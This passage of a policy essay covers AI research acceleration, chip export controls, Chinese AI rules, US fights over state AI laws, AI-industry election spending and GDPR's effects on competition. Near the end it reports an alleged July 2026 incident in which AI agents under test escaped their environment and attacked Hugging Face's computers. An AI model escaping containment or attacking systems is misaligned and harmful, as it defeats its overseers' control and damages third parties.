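Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is understandable for a company with a lead to protect, but it means that the public, and any legislature deciding whether to regulate, has to trust METR's judgment and can see only the evidence Anthropic chose to reveal. METR took no payment for the work, but one member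 of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on two things, the compute used to train it and the quality of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important,

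*rate of improvement in methods = √(labor × experimental compute).*

With the same experimental compute, a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times as much labor, because labor has to rise by the square of the improvement. Cotra then adjusts for new ideas getting harder to find and estimates roughly ten times, but is very uncertain about that figure. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the trend compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

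This is the best argument that a lead of a few months might become durable, but it assumes that the follower does not speed up. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader's pace doubles today. The next table shows their positions one year later. The middle column gives the lead in months of progress at the old pace, and the right-hand column gives how many months earlier the leader was where the follower is at that point.

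| What happens | Lead at the old pace | Lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 months | 9 months |
| The follower also doubles, once it reaches the leader's starting level | 12 months | 6 months |

If the follower never speeds up, it ends the year behind by eighteen months of work at its own pace. If it speeds up as soon as its models are good enough, the lag returns to six calendar months, but those six months now represent twice as much progress. The gap in ability could therefore be growing even though AISI found that the lag has stayed broadly the same.

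Public comparisons have not yet shown such a difference. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, but the gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence shrank over the following months. Chinese laboratories may have sped up too, or copied the results through distillation, or the extra progress may be mostly in models that nobody outside the companies can test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace has hardly changed, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

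A follower also needs compute to speed up in this way, because running thousands of AI researchers takes thousands of chips. This gives the American government a reason to care about chips, one largely unrelated to any single model.

### Chip controls, the exception to deregulation

The Trump administration has removed rules on what American companies may build and added rules on where the chips may go. These policies are consistent as a strategy for a race, since the first aims to speed up the United States and the second to slow down China. But export controls are also demanding regulation, because they require chip makers and data centers to investigate their customers, apply for licenses and turn away business. The administration would not need them if it expected speed alone to produce a durable lead.

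The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and controlled the parameters of some models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule in the same document that imposed new controls on China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

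Under the old controls, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. According to BIS (2026), the new controls are meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

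The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Anthropic was using the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. The rule counts linked data centers together, which stops an operator from splitting a large customer among small sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

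The rule is too new for its effects to show. Research that Stewart mentions found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, which suggests that losing access to rented chips would hurt Chinese developers.

Opponents of the controls can point out that Chinese models came much closer to American ones during four years of restrictions, and that Chinese engineers may have learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce. Smugglers also get around the rules. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The controls may also help Chinese chip makers improve, because Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from them, which gives them more money to invest.

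None of this proves that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. Remote access to chips was also legal in many cases until last month, so the past four years show only how the controls worked with that loophole. I expect the controls to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, but to do little against distillation, which needs comparatively few chips.

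Chip controls also change the argument about safety rules, because a government with effective controls can adopt stricter rules at home without losing its lead. A domestic rule that takes up one month of American developers' time in every twelve slows them by about 8 percent. If chip controls slow Chinese developers by at least as much, the American lead doesn't shrink. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists chip export controls among the policies that Anthropic has supported and calls for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

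### The rules China keeps

Chinese AI companies must follow several sets of rules, though American advocates of deregulation often imply that they compete without any. A required security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by six months. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values" and protect users' data. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata, which is roughly what Abiri recommends for the United States.

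China relaxed some of these rules before they took effect. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Under the final version, companies need only take effective measures to improve the data, and there is no retraining deadline. Because the measures cover only products for the public, Chinese law regulates what laboratories may build much less strictly than what citizens may read.

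Beijing has also used regulation to direct investment. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that the government's campaign against internet platforms was partly meant to push large technology companies toward core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. If so, regulating one industry sped up development in another.

China's developers closed most of the gap under these rules, which counts against the view that oversight makes a country lose the AI race. But the rules mostly concern political speech, so China's progress is weak evidence about the burden of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

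China also restricts technology exports. In August 2020 its government added personalized recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need a license to export. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok, which the American government was then pressing ByteDance to divest.

Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes this release of open weights as a strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent, and says that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they first gave away. The committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. It concedes that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight model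 matches them on price and performance. Companies may be choosing these models simply because they are a better deal, whatever the Chinese government intends.

### Countries without chips or leading models

A narrow gap between the United States and China benefits most other countries because having a choice of two suppliers gives them some bargaining power. They would lose most of that power if either supplier gained a durable lead. AlgeriaTech draws this conclusion for Algeria, recommending that the country use Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's at home to reduce its dependence on expensive American platforms.

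A ministry that downloads an open-weight model is more independent than one that subscribes to a model, because it can keep running the model on its own computers after a diplomatic quarrel, and neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch it off. But the ministry will fall behind if it never gets the next version. It also has to check the model itself. The House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and few small countries have a testing institute.

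Running the model still takes chips, and the American rule of November 2026 also restricts exports to countries other than China. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their transactions. A Malaysian firm may therefore need Washington's permission to build a data center in Malaysia, even though an American competitor building there would not.

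The exemption makes smuggling easier to police, because American officials have more power over American companies. It also gives the largest American cloud companies an advantage in five countries that have no vote on it. This is far short of unilateral dominance, but it shows how a policy meant to preserve one country's lead can also make other countries' markets for computing power more concentrated.

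## The American attempt to override state AI laws

While the Trump administration was tightening controls on chips, it was also trying to stop American states from regulating AI. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of the AI-specific rules that American companies must follow come from the states. Supporters of a federal override argue that the states will write fifty sets of rules and that startups will suffer most from them. Opponents reply that without state laws the largest developers would be accountable to almost nobody.

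Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws with a moratorium, an executive order and lawsuits, and a bipartisan group has drafted a bill. None of these efforts had overturned a state AI law by early December 2026, though Colorado had rewritten its own under pressure.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Republicans put the ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need sixty votes. Budget bills may contain only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, which states would have had to give up to keep their AI laws.

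The ban was almost purely deregulatory because it set no federal standard to replace the state laws it would block. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned that compromise and proposed removing the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

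That margin overstates the opposition, because the ban was certain to lose by then and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn by attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Even though Republicans controlled both chambers, Congress would not cancel state rules without replacing them.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

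On December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill effort failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it can't bind a state legislature or repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, Congress can override state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by issuing a rule under power that Congress gave it. Congress has overridden state laws in other industries, as with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

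The order therefore relies on indirect methods.

| Instrument | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department | Sue a state, or join a company's suit | A judge must find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law |
| Commerce Department review | Identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force | The list has no legal force |
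| Conditions on broadband grants | Withhold part of the money from states with such laws | Congress decides the terms of a grant |
| Federal communications and trade agencies | Propose a national disclosure standard, or argue that a state law conflicts with federal law on deception | The agencies need authority from Congress |

The grant conditions affect the largest sums. They apply to the money left from a $42 billion broadband program, created in 2021, once states have paid to build their networks. But the Supreme Court has required Congress since 1981 to state the conditions of a federal grant clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. The 2021 law has no condition about AI, so a state that lost money would have a good argument in court.

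The Supreme Court has also weakened a common argument in the lawsuits, that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates a product that companies sell nationwide. In 2023, the Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law alone. Even without being upheld in court, the order can still discourage an uncountable number of state bills, because a legislator in a poor rural state may drop a bill, or never introduce it, rather than risk the broadband money.

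### Colorado rewrites its law

The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado passed the law in 2024, and it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Companies that develop or use such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

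On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, a law firm's commentary, describes the move as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. First, the state required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking system produces worse results for one race or sex. The department reasoned that a company can equalize results between groups only by taking race or sex into account, so the state was forcing companies to discriminate. Second, the state exempted some discrimination meant to increase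 diversity.

The second point is narrower and probably stronger, since it concerns different treatment that the law expressly allowed. If a court accepted the first, it would also cast doubt on federal employment law in general, which has recognized disparate impact since a Supreme Court decision in 1971. Congress wrote that recognition into statute in 1991.

The court never had to decide, because Colorado repealed the law on May 14, 2026, and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which companies must follow from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosure requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold in October,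 when the attorney general was preparing a hearing on detailed rules.

Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with the law from the start. They had already postponed it once, and efforts to amend it were under way when xAI sued. The lawsuit probably hastened a retreat that many of them wanted anyway. Federal officials kept using the law as an example after its repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned it.

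A second suit has gone worse for xAI. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts from a picture that doesn't show them, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department again supported the company. On September 4 a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the free speech question remains open.

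Lawsuits challenge one law at a time, while state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so litigation is a poor way to remove a patchwork of state laws. It works better as a warning to states that have not yet passed AI laws.

### What the frontier laws require

The state laws most relevant to the dominance of a few developers are California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

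These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

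SB 53 doesn't require a license or let officials stop a release. A developer can write a fairly weak plan and comply by following it. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The more serious penalty may be public embarrassment, since customers and reporters can compare what a company promised with what it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began as a somewhat tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold. The act gives developers only seventy-two hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office to oversee developers.

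Illinois also has a frontier safety law. In June 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, grouped it with the California and New York laws and described the three as laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, want to move those requirements into federal law. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues from both parties released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but would not block laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

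Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would replace the state rules it removed with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans much like those in California, with the same revenue threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. The plans would also cover how developers protect unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold that broke the rules for a whole year could owe $365 million, or 73 percent of its revenue. The draft would also require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

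On paper, the draft's new federal standards are stricter than SB 53 for the companies they cover. State attorneys general could still enforce them, according to Trahan's office. Even so, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and safety groups attacked it.

Their main objection concerned future laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in 2027 would have to persuade Congress to act. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

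The case for a national rule on AI development is stronger than this dispute suggests. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict rule on training in one large state becomes the rule for the whole country. If California sets that rule, people in Ohio can't vote out the legislators who passed it. A state law on hiring software raises this problem less, because a company can follow it in one state and not in another.

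That argument supports a national standard, but not necessarily a ban on stricter state laws. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is why they would dislike this approach and why opponents of preemption like it.

### Do fifty sets of rules hurt small firms most?

Obernolte presents a clear federal framework as a way to promote innovation, and supporters of preemption usually argue that a patchwork of state laws hurts startups. Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose a company sells hiring software in ten states and spends $30,000 per state on legal fees and paperwork to comply with each state's law. The $300,000 total is 15 percent of revenue for a startup that earns $2 million a year, but 0.06 percent for a company that earns $500 million.

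The frontier laws don't work this way, because a startup with $2 million in revenue is far below their main threshold. It is also very unlikely to train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour.

A small startup that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model, adapting it to a particular purpose, might arguably become a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because the law counts the calculations in a model's original training as well as in any later fine-tuning. The startup would then have to publish some basic information and report serious incidents, but it would not have to produce the safety plan that California requires of large developers. The state could remove the doubt by amending one definition.

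Other state laws do reach small companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, regardless of their revenue. Colorado's original law covered small developers of hiring or lending systems, though it exempted some businesses with fewer than fifty employees from part of the paperwork. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, but mostly larger employers file the notices that include this disclosure.

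The startup argument is therefore a reasonable complaint about laws on how businesses use AI, but a weak one about the frontier laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would do little about that complaint because it leaves rules on use in place, so a startup selling hiring software in ten states would still face ten laws. The draft would help small developers a little by blocking California's AB 2013. It would also block part of the state's watermarking law, but that law applies only to AI services with more than a million monthly users.

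The largest developers would gain most from the draft's preemption, which would shield them from stricter state laws on training for three years. In exchange, they would face federal audits and much higher fines. Whether that is deregulation depends on what the states would otherwise have passed. New York copied much of California's law, which suggests that state laws on frontier models were already becoming more uniform without Congress.

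### The industry's election money

Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of that money on electing the people who regulate them, and lighter rules could then make them richer. The 2026 elections were the first large test of this feedback loop.

The attempt to override state AI laws works mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates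 backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which favors mandatory federal testing. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Each network has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

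AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives a narrower figure of just over $29 million, which covers only direct spending by pro-AI groups and leaves out nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. Even the larger figure is less than 0.01 percent of a year's capital spending on AI, and the companies could easily have spent ten times as much.

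#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Nearly 30 percent of the $79 million went to a single race, the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Outside spending from all sources exceeded $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

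After Bores lost, a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could reasonably conclude that doing so might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But the loss is poor evidence that the advertising worked, because the side supporting Bores spent almost twice as much. Leading the Future disliked the AI law that Bores helped write, but Micah Lasher, who won the nomination, also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose such laws.

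#### The general election

The pro-AI side then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, who attributes this caution to public anger about data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million left, according to Stan.

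The next table shows how some of the committees' candidates did.

| Race | AI committee spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center committee | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |
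| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election from a group of workers and activists who favor regulation | Buckhout lost |
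| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million, lower than Sataua's figure. The winner, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the money with the nickname "Data Center Darline".

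White also calculated that crypto and AI committees together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The losing total is a poor measure of how AI money performed, because more than $64 million of it came from cryptocurrency companies in one Ohio race. The AI results also closely followed party lines. Most Republicans lost, whether their AI money came from opponents or supporters of regulation, and Democrats did so well that a committee backing only them would have appeared very successful.

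The elections broke the loop at one point but didn't show that it can't work. The industry's money didn't overcome a national swing in races that voters were watching. It may work better when few people are watching, as in a state legislative primary, or when it goes to a member of Congress who is certain to win and will remember the gift. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. But the donors still have their fortunes and can try something else.

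Public First's role shows that the AI industry is divided over regulation. Much of the money in favor of AI rules also came from people who own or run an AI company. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, and it may also be able to afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor could. Because both sides of the debate depend on AI fortunes, a victory for regulation wouldn't by itself spread power more widely.

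#### What voters want

Americans are worried about AI, but they may not support any particular law. Rouhandeh reports that more than 75 percent had fears and concerns about AI's growth in a September 2026 CNN poll, and that seven in ten oppose the construction of data centers. Gallup's question in spring 2025 was more useful because it made people choose between safety rules and speed. About 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

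That answer is a direct rejection of the bargain that Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, but it leaves open whether the rules should come from Washington or from the states. The clearest vote in November was also on another subject, AI data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills and have no opinion on frontier models.

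### Where matters stand

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A ban on state AI laws with nothing to replace them, like the one attempted in 2025, now has almost no chance.

A strict federal law is also unlikely, because Trump can veto it and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) sees this as an opening for light rules aimed at core concerns. The obvious deal would resemble the Obernolte–Trahan draft, with Democrats accepting some preemption in return for federal safety duties that Trump is willing to sign into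 law. If the two sides can't agree, state laws will continue to accumulate.

The administration has taken a larger role in overseeing AI than Trump's 2025 policies suggested it would. In June 2026, days before the draft's release, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. Developers can still decline a review, and a later president could cancel the reviews without Congress.

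California went further in November 2026 and sued OpenAI, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public, according to KGTV's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had escaped. California still has to prove these allegations.

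The suit shows how much power a state can have without a new AI law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate modern AI. If California wins, a court in San Francisco could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and the company would probably have to make those changes for all its users. The Obernolte–Trahan draft might not prevent this, since it blocks only state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

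## Europe: what data protection law did to competition, and the postponed AI Act

Most American AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on startups. Economists have, however, studied what happened to companies covered by an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. The GDPR governs personal data and not AI models, but it is the best available test of the claim that strict digital rules favor large firms.

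The GDPR applies to any company, European or foreign, that targets people in the EU and handles their personal data. Personal data includes names, addresses and cookies, which are small files a website uses to recognize a returning browser. A company needs a legal ground for using this data, often the person's consent. It must keep the data secure, delete it on request and report leaks. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

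### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg selected the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, more than 27,000 in total after removing overlaps. They visited every site repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made their browser appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors it contacted.

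One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so vendor concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

Johnson and colleagues calculated a vendor's share by dividing the number of sites that used it by the total for all vendors in its category. They then added up the squares of the shares, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) that competition authorities use when they review mergers:

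*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

With shares in percent, the index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. Suppose three vendors have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, which gives an index of 3,800. If the largest then loses a tenth of its customers and the other two each lose a quarter of theirs, the index rises to about 4,050 because the largest vendor now has a larger share of a smaller market.

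The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that site owners, not visitors, caused it. An owner who may be held responsible for what a vendor does with personal data has good reason to choose a well-known vendor with a large legal department.

By the end of 2018, however, the number of vendors and their concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Concentration among advertising vendors had risen by 25 percent in the first week and was still 6 percent above its earlier level at the end of the year.

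The rebound has two plausible explanations. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting effect. Or site owners may have relaxed when they saw that regulators weren't issuing fines, which didn't begin in this industry until December 2020. If the second explanation is right, stricter enforcement would have made the concentration last longer. The study has no data on prices, so it can't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

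*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for eighteen months, similarly found that most vendors lost market share and Google gained it.

The GDPR increased competition in one small market, the software that websites use to ask visitors for consent. Fewer than twenty companies offered it before the law. The leader, Iubenda, served more than 40 percent of the sites that used such software, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024). Newcomers quickly eroded its lead, and thirty more entered in 2020 alone. Regulation can create business for small firms as well as destroy it, but this gain makes up for little of the increased concentration in advertising.

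### Fewer new apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for their paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of the store, and that the rate of new app launches then fell by 47 percent.

The apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The new apps that were never released are a more serious concern, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. If they could, a costly rule would deter only apps that would have failed. The researchers found that the number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. They estimate that in the long run the GDPR would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32 percent,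 not counting any gain in privacy.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that developers had not updated, its first removal on that scale in ten years. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, in line with an earlier decline.

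This criticism badly weakens the claim about apps that left, but it weakens the claim about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't be the reason. But Apple had tightened its rules against template-based apps in 2017, so the GDPR may not have caused the whole drop there either.

The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app that was already finished. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. The GDPR clearly kept some apps off the market, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

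### Investors who stayed away

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, studied venture capital, the money investors put into young companies for a share of ownership, by comparing deals in Europe and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European ventures made 26 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The decline was 30 percent for companies less than three years old and 31 percent for those that depended most on data.

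An American investment boom probably doesn't explain Europe's relative decline, because the researchers got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States. A more serious limit is that the data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the decline was larger in the first six months than in the months that followed.

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors led about 21 percent fewer deals in the EU. The number led by European investors fell by 13 percent, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Americans also became more likely to invest as junior partners alongside Europeans, which replaced part of the lost money.

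Complying with the GDPR cost a European startup the same whoever owned it, so compliance costs alone can't easily explain why American investors pulled back more than European ones. Uncertainty is a better explanation, because the law contains vague standards that courts had not yet interpreted, and an investor in Paris could probably judge the risk better than one in California. Some of the damage therefore came from unclear rules, and an equally strict but more precise law might have avoided it.

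### How large the costs were

Later research on ordinary companies found smaller effects. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied 276,638 companies outside the EU and compared those that sold a lot to European consumers with those that sold little. Profits fell 2.1 percent at technology companies with more exposure to Europe, but their sales did not fall. Smaller companies suffered most. The loss faded after about a year, which is consistent with much of the cost being a one-time expense. Companies also filed more patents on technology for complying with the law, which fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. The sample overrepresents large, established firms, and Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved causation.

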